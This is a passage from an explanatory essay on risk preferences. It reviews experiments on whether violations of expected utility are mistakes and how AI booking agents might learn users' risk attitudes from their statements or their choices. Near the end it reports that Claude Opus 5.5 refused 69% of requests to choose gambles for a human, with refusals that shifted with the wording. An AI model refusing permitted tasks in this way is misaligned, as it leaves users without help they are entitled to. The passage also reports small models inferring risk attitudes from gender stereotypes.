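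Reconsidering didn't clearly make the students more or less cautious. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model with constant relative risk aversion and random error. The variance of the error fell by about 70%, but average risk aversion didn't change systematically. The raw choices shifted somewhat toward the riskier options. In the model, this happens because most of these students preferred the risky options all along, so many of their cautious choices were errors. That explanation depends on the model being right, and it may not apply to older or more cautious people.

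### The contradiction they kept

One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Some students chose differently at 50 depending on whether the plan also included the decision at 35, in which they had turned down the sure $100,000. The options at 50 were identical in both cases. Students were inconsistent in this way 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. (The paper's introduction names a neighboring axiom as the exception, but its detailed results identify this one.)

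Perhaps the sure payment they had given up became their reference point. If so, these people care partly about what they could have had, and an agent shouldn't correct for that. But Benjamin and colleagues' model of this idea predicted that turning down the sure payment would make people take more risk at 50. In the data, roughly as many choices became more cautious as became riskier.

A more general worry is that students revised their choices to please the experimenter. The pairs that already agreed only partly guard against this, because a student who thinks the experimenter wants consistency will leave those alone too. The researchers also admit to some unintended hints. The screen said that a student had chosen one option in one question "but" another in a different question, and the options kept the same letters across formats. Students explained only about 1% of revisions as trying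 to do what the experimenters wanted, though people may not notice or admit this. The contradiction that persisted is better evidence, since students who only wanted to please should have removed it as well.

### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, began with the axioms instead of the choices. They showed 110 people, mostly Ohio State students, six axioms as simple rules, with colored circles standing for gambles. For each rule, people could let it choose for them or choose for themselves, and either decision could determine their pay. The researchers also included the opposite of each rule. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C gets C over A.

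People let the real rules choose for them about 85% of the time and the opposite rules about 10%. But people who had adopted a rule were no better at following it when they chose between gambles. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't adopted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers then showed people each conflict between a rule they had adopted and the gambles they had chosen. In 47% of cases people changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13% they gave up the rule, and in 37% they left the contradiction unresolved. When the conflict was with one of the opposite rules, they changed their choices in only 20% of cases and gave up the rule in 35%, so they were not just obeying whatever rule they were shown.

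The results are much weaker for *independence*, the axiom behind the best-known contradictions. Under this axiom, if someone prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, shouldn't reverse the preference. The common ratio effect violates independence because cutting both probabilities to a quarter amounts to mixing each gamble with a 75% chance of nothing. Although 83% of people adopted independence, they changed their gambles to fit it in only 34% of conflicts and left 47% unresolved.

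In an online follow-up with 500 participants, people changed their gambles to fit independence in 31% of conflicts and changed them to fit its opposite at the same rate. These revisions therefore provide little evidence that people changed their gambles because they found independence appealing. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their gambles as to give up independence, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. This difference is only a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people revise toward independence because they have thought more carefully.

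Benjamin and colleagues suspect that the method overstates how much people support the axioms. A rule about colored circles sounds sensible, and the screen shows no reasons to break it, such as how people would feel if they gave up a sure prize and won nothing.

### When people stand by their violations

Experiments that do mention such reasons tend to reach the opposite conclusion. The economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated Slovic and Tversky's small 1974 study with real payments and many more participants, giving people arguments about the particular choices they had made instead of abstract rules. They tested a close relative of independence called the *sure-thing principle*, the rule that people should ignore any circumstance in which both options pay the same. Reflection seems to have created a contradiction in this case, because participants systematically broke the principle only after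 reading the arguments, according to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024).

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in the latest version of the same paper, changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design to make it less favorable to the axioms. They left out the opposite rules, which may have made the real ones look good by comparison. They called the rules "choice assistants". People reviewed all their choices related to a rule at once, whether or not any of them broke it. The screens also made it easy to see what each gamble would have paid if the other had won, as in this example:

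| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first is better by the axiom of *dominance*, which rules out taking a gamble with a lower chance of doing well and no compensating advantage. But somebody who takes the first gamble has a 20% chance of getting nothing when the second would have paid €30, so a person who hates regret has a reason to take the second.

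Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up adopting the axiom and changing her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she declined the axiom and still broke it. About 70% of the violations that clearly fit one of these definitions were intentional. They could classify fewer than half of their 237 participants. Of those, 52% had intentionally broken at least one axiom (about 23% of all participants), 24% had only made mistakes, and 24% had never broken any.

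| Axiom | Violations that people changed to fit the axiom (Nielsen and Rehbeck) | Clear cases that were intentional (Herweg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way between equivalent gambles | 79% | 75% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 73% |
| Branch independence: ignore a payoff that both options share | 55% | 91% |
| Dominance | 29% | 45% |

Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who broke an axiom they had adopted, leaving out those who never accepted it. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data the same way, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom, to 43% for transitivity and 13% for dominance.

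Their broader measure has the opposite weakness. If someone declines a choice assistant because she likes making her own decisions, and then leaves everything as it was, her violation counts as intentional. This can't explain all the intentional cases, because in 29% of them people changed their minds about the axiom, which takes some effort.

Both studies leave little doubt that people reject a dominated option when the dominance is easy to see. Herweg and colleagues showed the same gambles to another 112 people, with the payoffs listed in order and no indication of what the other gamble would have paid, and nobody chose the worse one. An agent can safely refuse to book a flight that costs more, arrives later and has no other advantage, even if the traveler once booked one like it. The agent has much less reason to treat her choice as a mistake when she pays extra for certainty.

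### The same patterns without any risk

Researchers can also test whether a pattern is a mistake by looking for it where no preference about risk could cause it. Suppose a bag holds 100 tickets, 10 marked $30 and 90 marked $0. If a person will receive the amount on one ticket drawn at random, the bag is a gamble that pays $3 on average. If she will instead receive the total of all the tickets divided by 100, she will get exactly $3. She might reasonably value the gamble at $5 because she likes long shots, but if she also values the certain payment at $5, she has made a mistake.

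In 2024, the economist Ryan Oprea compared gambles with riskless tasks of this sort. The patterns that prospect theory describes appeared in both, and people who showed them in one tended to show them in the other. Oprea concluded that the patterns reflect the difficulty of adding up the value of a complicated option rather than attitudes to risk, and that policymakers shouldn't treat them as preferences.

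The main objection is that people may not have realized that the riskless tasks involved no risk. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), which disputes Oprea's conclusion, describes the exchange that followed. Banki, Simonsohn and two other researchers reanalyzed Oprea's data in 2025 and found that the patterns in riskless tasks came disproportionately from people who had made errors in a comprehension quiz. Oprea replied that the people who made those errors were inattentive and took the same shortcuts in every task. He also argued that the quiz had corrected the misunderstandings, since it told people when they were wrong and their answers improved as they went.

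Bernheim and colleagues tested both replies in their own experiments. If quiz errors only identified careless people, then people who made no errors should have shown weaker patterns in the risky tasks too. Their patterns were slightly stronger, although Oprea found the reverse in his data. People who made quiz errors were also more likely to be confused later about whether a task involved risk, even though they had received corrections.

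### Three tests of the same choices

The dispute over Oprea's method was part of a larger comparison. Bernheim and colleagues ran experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions to evaluate three ways of detecting flawed choices. They call a choice *improvable* if someone who knew the person's aims and could calculate perfectly would have chosen differently.

A typical question offered a sure $14 or $16 against a 50% chance of $30. The sure amount was always $1 above or below the gamble's average, so a risk-neutral person would take the sure amount half the time. Other questions divided both probabilities by five to test for the common ratio effect, which the researchers measured as the drop in the share of people who chose the safer option.

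The most established method checks whether people understand what they are choosing. Before each choice, some participants filled in a table with the chance and payoff of every ticket. They took the sure amount 75% of the time when they filled it in correctly and 67% when they made errors. The common ratio effect was also larger when the table was correct, at 15 percentage points compared with 8. Misreading the options therefore doesn't explain the preference for the sure amount or the common ratio effect. But in the riskless tasks, where there is a right answer, this check missed about a quarter of the wrong choices, so it could easily miss errors in the risky tasks too.

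A newer method, which asks people how confident they are, gave the opposite result. When people rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, they took the safer option only 43% of the time, compared with 78% for their other choices, and the common ratio effect reversed. Taken at face value, this means the riskier choices were the mistakes.

That conclusion depends on what people mean by low confidence. In a second experiment, Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were unsure. For half of the risky choices that people were unsure about, the main reason was that the option they had picked might turn out badly. Only 22% of these choices had a main reason that suggests people could have decided better, such as not having understood the options. If the traveler says she is unsure about a tight connection, an agent shouldn't assume that she regrets choosing it, because she may just know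 that she could miss it.

The third method was Oprea's comparison with riskless tasks. It first seemed to show that caution and the common ratio effect were both errors, but the match largely disappeared once fewer people were confused:

| Experiment | Risky tasks: safer option chosen | Risky tasks: common ratio effect | Riskless tasks: "safer" option chosen | Riskless tasks: "common ratio effect" |
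|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, no table before choosing | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
| Main experiment, table before choosing | 74% | 15 points | 55% | 6 points |
| Follow-up in Oprea's style, with reminders that there is no risk | 76% | 10 points | 53% | 2 points |
| Same follow-up, with or without reminders, people with no quiz errors | 81% | 16 points | 49% | 0 points |

The safe choices in the first column are for questions with a sure amount. In the riskless tasks, a person who made no errors would choose the "safer" option 50% of the time and show no common ratio effect.

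This is strong evidence against using the riskless tasks to dismiss caution as an error. Complexity still matters, since people got about 27% of the riskless tasks wrong even with reminders, but their errors no longer leaned toward the safer option. The result removes one argument that people don't really want to be cautious over small bets, but it doesn't prove that they do. Bernheim and colleagues accept that none of the three methods can reliably find all the mistakes.

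### Discarding only what is shown to be flawed

When the tests are this incomplete, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Douglas Bernheim's approach to welfare economics starts with all of a person's choices and discards only those shown to be flawed. Passing one test doesn't prove that a choice is sound, because it might still fail another. Wrongly discarding a good choice is worse than keeping a bad one, because it gives others an excuse to overrule the person.

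On this view, evidence can show that someone misunderstood her options, but not that she has the wrong aims. Bernheim and colleagues give the example of people who drink too much soda. A researcher could show that these people don't know the health risks, or that they forget about them. But if someone knows and remembers everything relevant and still thinks the drink is worth it, no further fact will prove that she gives too little weight to her health.

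An agent could apply this rule quite easily. It would ignore the traveler's purchase of medical insurance if she dropped the cover on learning the true odds, and keep the purchases she made knowing them. But the remaining choices may still contradict each other. If she prefers the tight connection under one description and the long layover under another, and she understood both, the agent cannot use the rule to choose between those two preferences.

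### Is there a consistent preference underneath?

Many economists hope to go further and work out what a person would choose if she made no errors. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden called this *preference purification* in 2016 and argued that it rests on a dubious picture of the mind. The approach assumes that a faulty psychological shell distorts the consistent preferences of a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, but psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent.

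They imagine a man in a cafeteria who takes either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. With perfect attention, memory and logic, he might still want whichever dessert he sees first. He hasn't made an error of reasoning, so removing errors won't reveal which dessert he "really" prefers. The same objection applies to a learner that fits prospect theory to the traveler's choices and then deletes the loss aversion and probability weighting. The remaining preferences are consistent, but nobody has shown that they are hers.

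The Cornell experiment gives some support to each side. If students had consistent underlying preferences, their revised choices should have matched across the two sessions more often than their first choices did. The match rate was only slightly higher, at 72.2% for final choices compared with 68.1% for first choices. When students explained why they had revised a choice, 46% said they had made a mistake, which fits with a hidden preference. Another 38% said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret this as students coming to understand their preferences better, but it could equally mean that the experiment created new ones.

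The philosopher Daniel Hausman has defended a more modest version of purification. As Benjamin and colleagues summarize it, a purified preference is an account of what matters most to a person, which she can accept or dispute. It doesn't have to exist inside her beforehand. An agent could tell the traveler, "You seem to mind arriving a day late much more than losing a few hundred dollars," and let her correct it. Her answer would be useful whether she already had that preference or formed it while answering.

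### Can it be rational to violate expected utility?

Reconsideration experiments usually treat a move toward expected utility as correcting an error. The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in 2013 that some violations are rational. Under expected utility theory, a person decides how much she values each outcome, but must then average those values, weighted by probability. Buchak thinks she may also decide how much the worst possibilities should count compared with the best. Two people could agree on the odds and on the value of every outcome, and still reasonably disagree about whether a good chance of a gain makes up for a small chance of disaster.

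In her theory, a person starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. For three outcomes, from worst to best, the value of a gamble is

u(worst) + r(chance of middle or best)·[u(middle) − u(worst)] + r(chance of best)·[u(best) − u(middle)]

Here r is a function, not the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less, so the person is cautious even if every dollar is worth the same to her. She would value a coin flip for $100 or nothing at $25. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 0.5 would also value it at $25, but because each extra dollar is worth less to him.

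With r(p) = p² and u(x) = x, she would break the sure-thing principle:

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 20% chance of $5,000, 75% chance of $3,000, 5% chance of nothing | 0.95² × 3,000 + 0.20² × 2,000 | 2,787.50 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.25² × 3,000 | 187.50 |
| 20% chance of $5,000 | 0.20² × 5,000 | 200 |

She takes the sure $3,000 in the first pair and the chance of $5,000 in the second. Removing a 75% chance of $3,000 from both options in the first pair produces the second, so expected utility theory requires her to make the same choice in both. On Buchak's view, she has made no mistake, because the sure payment guarantees her a good minimum and neither option in the second pair does.

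For gains, Buchak's formula works the same way as cumulative prospect theory, so an agent can't tell from choices between gains whether a person has misjudged the odds or cares especially about the worst case. But Buchak's defense covers much less behavior than prospect theory describes. The formula has no reference point, so it doesn't justify switching flights because of the words "Save 2 hours" on a website. It keeps transitivity and dominance but gives up independence, the axiom that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants were reluctant to follow in practice.

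Critics reply that people who violate independence can abandon their own plans. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a person will get to choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. Someone who shows the common ratio effect would plan to gamble, because that plan gives her a 20% chance of 4,000 instead of a 25% chance of 3,000. But if she gets to choose, she takes the sure 3,000. A defender can answer that she should settle on a whole plan at the start and stick to it. The students at Cornell seem to have wanted their plans and later choices to agree. By the end of the second session, the two differed at most 11% of the time.

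That finding is awkward for Buchak's side, because anyone who accepts all the simple axioms in the Cornell experiment is committed to independence. People may therefore endorse each step of the argument and still resist the conclusion. It is hard to tell whether they have failed to follow the logic or noticed something the simple steps leave out.

Whether the agent should buy the traveler's $40 policy against a 5% chance of losing $500 depends on whether she would correct that choice on reflection. With r(p) = p², she would pay up to $48.75 for the policy, even knowing the odds and valuing every dollar equally. On Oprea's argument, most of what she pays above the average loss of $25 is probably an error. Buchak would call the extra a reasonable price for avoiding the worst case, and under Bernheim's rule the purchase would stand unless someone showed that she had misunderstood it. After the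 2026 experiments, the case for calling the extra payment an error is weak. If the agent has told her the odds and she still wants the policy, the agent should buy it.

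## Should an AI agent learn from what users say or from what they choose?

The traveler won't want to discuss the odds before every booking, so the agent will usually have to rely on what it already has, which is her description of herself, any instructions she has written, and her past bookings. These can point to different flights, and researchers seem to disagree about which to trust. Clatterbuck and colleagues favor asking people about themselves. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) found that an AI agent predicted people better from a few of their choices than from their written instructions.

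### The case for asking

Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against fitting a reward function to people's answers about hypothetical lotteries. Those answers are too sensitive to how the question is asked, and the traveler may score as more cautious than her neighbor on one test and less cautious on another. An agent that fits a detailed model to such answers will partly fit noise, and its predictions about her next trip will be less accurate.

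They have more confidence in general self-ratings and in track records. A booking agent could ask a traveler "How often do you miss your flight?" or look at her past bookings. She may misremember old trips, or want to sound sensible. Her bookings avoid both problems, and they are the same kind of decision the agent will make for her. But the agent can read too much into them, for example by concluding that she rejected an itinerary she never looked at.

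Their own proposal is deliberately coarse. The user rates her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the rating puts her in one of five preset classes. They illustrate the classes with how early the agent would get her to the airport for an international flight:

| Self-rating | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extremely risk averse | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | More risk averse than average | 4 hours |
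| 4–6 | Average (the default) | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | More risk seeking than average | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extremely risk seeking | 1 hour |

If the traveler rates herself 3, the agent starts by having her arrive four hours early. It can then adjust separately for each kind of decision. After a few trips, it might ask whether her layovers were too long or too short, but it wouldn't use her answer to decide how to invest her savings. If her behavior clashed badly with her rating, the agent could move her to another class.

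Clatterbuck and colleagues predict, but didn't test, that preset classes "may outperform" methods that rely on learning alone. The statistical argument is reasonable, because rough categories often predict better than detailed models when the data are few and noisy. The weak point is inferring a particular behavior from a general self-rating, since such ratings predict any one behavior only weakly. The arrival times are also illustrations, not estimates from data. Someone might arrive four hours early because she hates rushing, or because her airport has long lines.

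They also argue that with a fixed menu of classes, a developer can refuse to offer a reckless agent, which protects users and other people and limits the developer's liability. (OpenAI funded the work.) These may be good reasons to use classes, but they don't show that the classes would fit users well.

### Thirteen choices or a written prompt

Ellis and Huang directly compared people's choices with their instructions. In early 2026, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, and then each wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They could see their earlier choices while they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. They then made 13 more choices between similar lotteries.

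For each participant, the researchers set up two agents running on Claude Opus 4.5. One received the participant's first 13 choices, the other received only the prompt the participant had written, and both predicted the second 13 choices. Each participant's bonus depended on a randomly drawn decision, made either by the participant or by an agent, so participants had a reason to write a useful prompt. They didn't know that the researchers would score the agents against their later choices, so they had no reason to choose predictably.

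| What the agent received | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using an expected utility model instead of an AI agent | 75% |

The advantage of choices over prompts is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Out of 13 questions, the agent with no information got about 8.5 right, the one with the prompt 9.2, and the one with the choices 9.6. No agent could have been right every time, because people often answer the same question differently when they see it again.

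On easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better, the agent given the choices scored 99% and the agent given the prompt scored 95%. The scores were 69% and 66% on hard questions, and 70% and 66% on questions designed to produce the common ratio and common consequence effects.

The last row of the table is a model with constant relative risk aversion and logit noise, fitted separately to each person. It did as well as Claude, and the two made the same prediction 80% of the time. Claude therefore used the choices competently but got no more out of them than a two-parameter formula did. Adding prospect theory's extra parameters gave similar results.

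Two choices on hard questions were enough for an agent to do as well as it did with the prompt, and so were two on the questions about common ratio and common consequence effects. Two choices on easy questions weren't enough, probably because nearly everyone answers those the same way. Further choices helped, but each one added less. A booking agent could therefore learn much more from a traveler's answers to two questions about flights on which reasonable people would disagree than from seeing that she prefers a flight that is both cheaper and faster.

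### Why the prompts did worse

A few paragraphs describing a person's risk preference can hold most of the useful information in their choices. Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt for each participant from the same 13 choices and under the same instructions. An agent given only this prompt predicted 73% of the later choices, significantly more than an agent given the participant's own prompt and about as many as one given the choices themselves.

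Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, while people's averaged 239. Claude used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as people did, and people used "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude did. When a person's prompt was more similar to Claude's, the two agents' scores tended to be closer, but this similarity explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap between their scores.

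Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that some participants wrote down how they thought they *should* choose, while Claude summarized choices. If someone writes "take the higher average payment" and then takes the safer lottery, her prompt counts as wrong in the experiment, though she may think the choice was the mistake. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people who had adopted a rule for choosing gambles still broke it about as often as people who hadn't.

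The benefit also depended on which model wrote the prompt. In a repeat of the analysis with GPT-5.4, prompts written by GPT-5.4 led to 71% correct predictions, no better than people's own. With Claude's prompts, it predicted 74% correctly.

An agent could use this method to help the traveler write her instructions. It would draft a description from her bookings, such as "You accept tight connections when there is a later flight the same day, but you pay to avoid losing money," and let her edit it. Any changes she made would show where her record differs from what she wants. The agent could not learn this from the draft or the bookings alone.

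### Who should use which

Results varied widely from person to person, which the averages don't show. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

People who violated expected utility theory more often gained more from showing their choices. Each person had four chances in the first 13 questions to show a common ratio or common consequence effect, in either direction. The fitted averages were 77% with the prompt and 78% with the choices for someone who showed none, compared with 61% and 68% for someone who showed all four.

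Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more to explain. Someone who follows expected utility theory needs to describe only how much she values different amounts of money, while someone who also distorts probabilities has to describe that too. Noise could also explain why both agents did worse for such people, since a person who answered at random would show two of the four effects on average, and no agent could predict her. But noise doesn't easily explain why performance fell more with the prompt, since random answers would make the record of choices less useful as well.

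Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that went on to do better, which isn't significantly different from guessing. 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so most weren't being careless, but their expectations were wrong. On average, those who picked the agent based on the prompt expected it to do better, but it did worse. Those who picked the agent based on choices correctly expected it to do better but greatly overestimated the difference.

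These results probably exaggerate how badly people judge. The two agents disagreed on only 25% of questions, or about three out of 13 per person, so luck on one or two lotteries often decided which agent was "better". Someone who knew which agent would serve her best over hundreds of decisions could still have picked the one that did worse in this test. Luck also affects the figure of 28% of people for whom the prompt won, since some of them would presumably do better with the choices in a longer test. A booking agent should test whether a traveler's instructions or her history better predicts bookings it has set aside, rather than ask her which works better.

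### When the prompt and the choices conflict

An agent will usually have both kinds of evidence. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both the prompt and the choices, and looked at the questions on which the two led to different predictions. Claude's predictions matched the prompt's 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4's did so 49% of the time.

They attribute this to training. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a written set of principles, which in their account gives priority to a user's stated goals, while OpenAI relies on human ratings of responses. This is only a guess, because the experiment compared two finished models that differ in many other ways. Whatever the cause, a developer who swaps one model for another should expect the agent to weigh the same user's words differently.

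When the two predictions differed, the one based on choices was correct roughly 56% of the time and the one based on the prompt about 44%. This estimate follows from the published figures. Each question had two options, so exactly one prediction was correct whenever they differed, and the 25% of questions on which they differed must account for the entire 3-percentage-point gap in overall accuracy. Claude's habit of following the prompt would therefore have made its predictions slightly less accurate, unless it could tell which prompts deserved more trust.

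Accuracy matters, but an instruction also has authority. If the traveler writes "never book a connection under 90 minutes," the agent shouldn't book one just because her history predicts that she would. She may have written the rule because she is tired of running through airports. Clatterbuck and colleagues call this attitude "do as I say, not as I do". By contrast, "I'm a cautious person" only describes her, so the agent can reasonably let her bookings change how it interprets the statement.

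### Why both recommendations can be right

Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that choices between lotteries reveal much about decisions elsewhere in life. Ellis and Huang used people's choices between lotteries to predict their choices between other lotteries, which is a much easier task. Of the 13 later questions, five repeated earlier questions with slightly different numbers, and two repeated earlier questions with prizes ten times as large. The other six tested for the same common ratio and common consequence effects with new probabilities. The choices also involved real money, while many of the studies that Clatterbuck and colleagues criticize used imaginary prizes. Predicting 74% of such choices doesn't show that an agent could predict which flight someone would book or whether they would buy medical insurance.

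The statements also differed. Writing a prompt about how to choose between lotteries, with 13 examples on the screen, is very different from giving a general self-rating from 0 to 10. The experiment never gave an agent that rating, so it can't show whether the rating would have worked better or worse.

Finally, if a participant misjudged a lottery in the first half and made the same mistake in the second, an agent got credit for copying the mistake. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that scoring becomes difficult when a person's statements and choices conflict, for example because she is impatient or wants to look good, since her true preferences may then be unclear. Their results concern revealed preferences and provide little evidence about whether statements or choices come closer to what people would want on reflection.

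Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested self-ratings and lotteries on decisions closer to ordinary life. Their 254 participants completed the DOSPERT questionnaire on risky activities and three lottery price lists with $10 prizes, for which some participants were paid. Each also described two risky dilemmas of their own, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. They then read two AI responses to each dilemma and said which they preferred. One response came from Grok 4.20, which tends to give bolder advice, and the other from the more cautious GPT-5.6 Terra.

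People with higher scores on the questionnaire were more likely to prefer the bolder model's advice, while their choices between lotteries didn't predict which advice they preferred. This supports the doubts about lotteries, but it is moderate evidence at best. A significant result for one measure and not for another doesn't prove that the two differ, and three small price lists provide little information about anyone's risk preference. People may also have liked Grok's tone as much as its advice, and they may not follow bold advice even if they like it.

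In a second experiment, 293 people wrote advice for someone else's dilemma. Neither the questionnaire nor the lotteries predicted how risky their advice was. If the traveler tells a friend to quit a dull job, an agent reading her messages should not conclude that she would want a 45-minute connection.

Both sides can therefore accept that evidence should resemble the decision it informs. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend track records, and past bookings resemble future ones roughly as the first 13 lotteries resembled the second set. When the traveler faces a kind of decision she has never faced with the agent, asking her about that decision is probably better than relying on her lottery choices or her general self-rating.

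### Turning a description into a choice

A statement is useful only if the agent can act on it. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested whether two small language models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, could choose as a described person would. Another language model wrote the 400 short biographies, or personas, used in the test. Half described men and half described women, aged 20 to 60.

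The models readily labeled the personas. Llama called 94.5% of the women risk averse but only 24.5% of the men. It also invested $6.33 out of $10 in stocks when playing men, compared with $5.11 when playing women. But these differences disappeared when the models chose between lotteries and sure amounts. The researchers fitted prospect theory to those choices and got almost the same parameters for men and women, and for young and old.

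To fix this, Liu and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For each persona, the preferred response was a statement that matched its label, and the rejected response was one that didn't. A persona labeled risk seeking might get "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles" as the preferred response and a remark about liking lower-risk options as the rejected one. Training made the preferred statement more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with a copy of the model without this training.

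Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the result on new personas, written to be risk seeking or risk averse separately for gains and for losses. Nearly all the fitted parameters moved in the intended direction, and scores on a general knowledge test stayed the same. But the parameter for gains hardly changed, and in the published version of the paper they claim an improvement only for the loss parameters.

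Even that claim needs qualifying. For personas averse to risk in both gains and losses, Llama's average parameters imply that losing $100 mattered about 28% as much as gaining $100 before training, and about 37% as much after. A cautious person would give the loss more weight than the gain, so the trained model's parameters still described a bold person. Liu and colleagues also treat a larger exponent on losses as a sign of risk seeking, but in prospect theory's formula it makes a person more willing to accept a sure loss to avoid gambling on a bigger one. Some of the reported improvement was therefore a change in the wrong direction.

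The study included no real users. Llama and OLMo supplied the risk labels themselves, largely based on gender, and were then trained to act on them. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that inferring individual preferences from demographic data may amount to stereotyping, and this method could build the stereotype into the agent. An agent shouldn't infer how much risk the traveler would accept from the fact that she is a 55-year-old woman.

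Acting on a description may have become easier since then. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted almost as well from a detailed prompt as from the choices the prompt was based on. With a model that capable, the user's description probably limits accuracy more than the model's ability to follow it does, at least for simple lotteries.

### What an agent does before it knows the user

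A new user has no past bookings and may write only "find me a flight to Denver". The agent still has to choose, so its default matters a great deal. Mikaelson and colleagues tested models on gambles with no stated beneficiary, and also told them to choose for themselves, for another AI, or for a human by estimating what that person would prefer. The gamble was again an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 on their scale means indifference to risk.

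| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |

Most recent models are close to risk-neutral when choosing for themselves, and some are also close to risk-neutral when choosing for a person. Claude Opus 5 is more cautious, especially when choosing for a person. If the models treated travel time as they treat tokens, Opus 5 would choose a sure saving of 50 minutes over an even chance of saving two hours or nothing, and GPT-5.6 would take the gamble.

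Opus 5 also responded more to the details of a situation. In one scenario, a teachers' pension fund could take a safe return or a gamble with an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. Opus 5 often calculated that the gamble had the higher average and still chose the safe return, because the teachers couldn't easily absorb a shortfall. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also cautious about the pension fund, but decided almost every other scenario by arithmetic alone. Among replies that chose the option with the higher average, the share that ignored the scenario entirely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

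The default also becomes more cautious as the stakes rise. As the average payoff of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the share of that average that Opus 5 would give up to avoid the risk rose from about 5% to 15%. For GPT-5.6, it rose from zero to about 8%. A developer who tests an agent on cheap flights may therefore see it take more risk than it would with a user's savings.

Mikaelson and colleagues measured stability as the variation in a model's certainty equivalent across repeats of the same question, so a higher number means a less stable model. Opus 5 scored 0.31 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 all scored below 0.04. In one sentence, the researchers call Opus 5 "substantially more stable" than the others, but their figures show the opposite. Opus 5's answers also shifted by up to 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one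 at a time.

The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused 69% of the time when asked to choose tokens for a human, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis. Its refusals seem to depend on wording. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble was listed first and 1% of the time when the sure option was listed first.

All these gambles had even odds, which is a serious limitation for a booking agent. Missed connections and hospital bills are unlikely, and a model that is risk-neutral about a coin flip may not be risk-neutral about a 5% chance of losing $500. Lotteries may also be as poor a guide to the risk preferences of AI models as they are to those of people. Fish and colleagues found that models often treat small gambles as math problems. Among the 29 models that passed their checks for competence and consistency, answers to the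 DOSPERT questionnaire predicted how risky a model's advice was, but choices between lotteries did not.

The same study suggests that a default adapts little to the user. The probability that a model recommended the riskier option rose by about 5 percentage points for each additional point on the model's own questionnaire score, which runs from 1 to 7. It rose by about 3 percentage points for each additional point on the user's score, which could be due to chance. The models saw only the user's description of the dilemma, so they may have had little information about the user. The two estimates are also too close to establish which score matters more.

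A risk-neutral default is probably too bold for most people, given how many of Holt and Laury's subjects were cautious even over small prizes. A developer should therefore base the default on what typical travelers accept on similar trips, and retest it whenever the underlying model changes. Otherwise, replacing GPT-5.6 with Opus 5 could change which flight a new user gets, even if she tells the agent the same things.

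## How can a system combine conflicting evidence and act on it?

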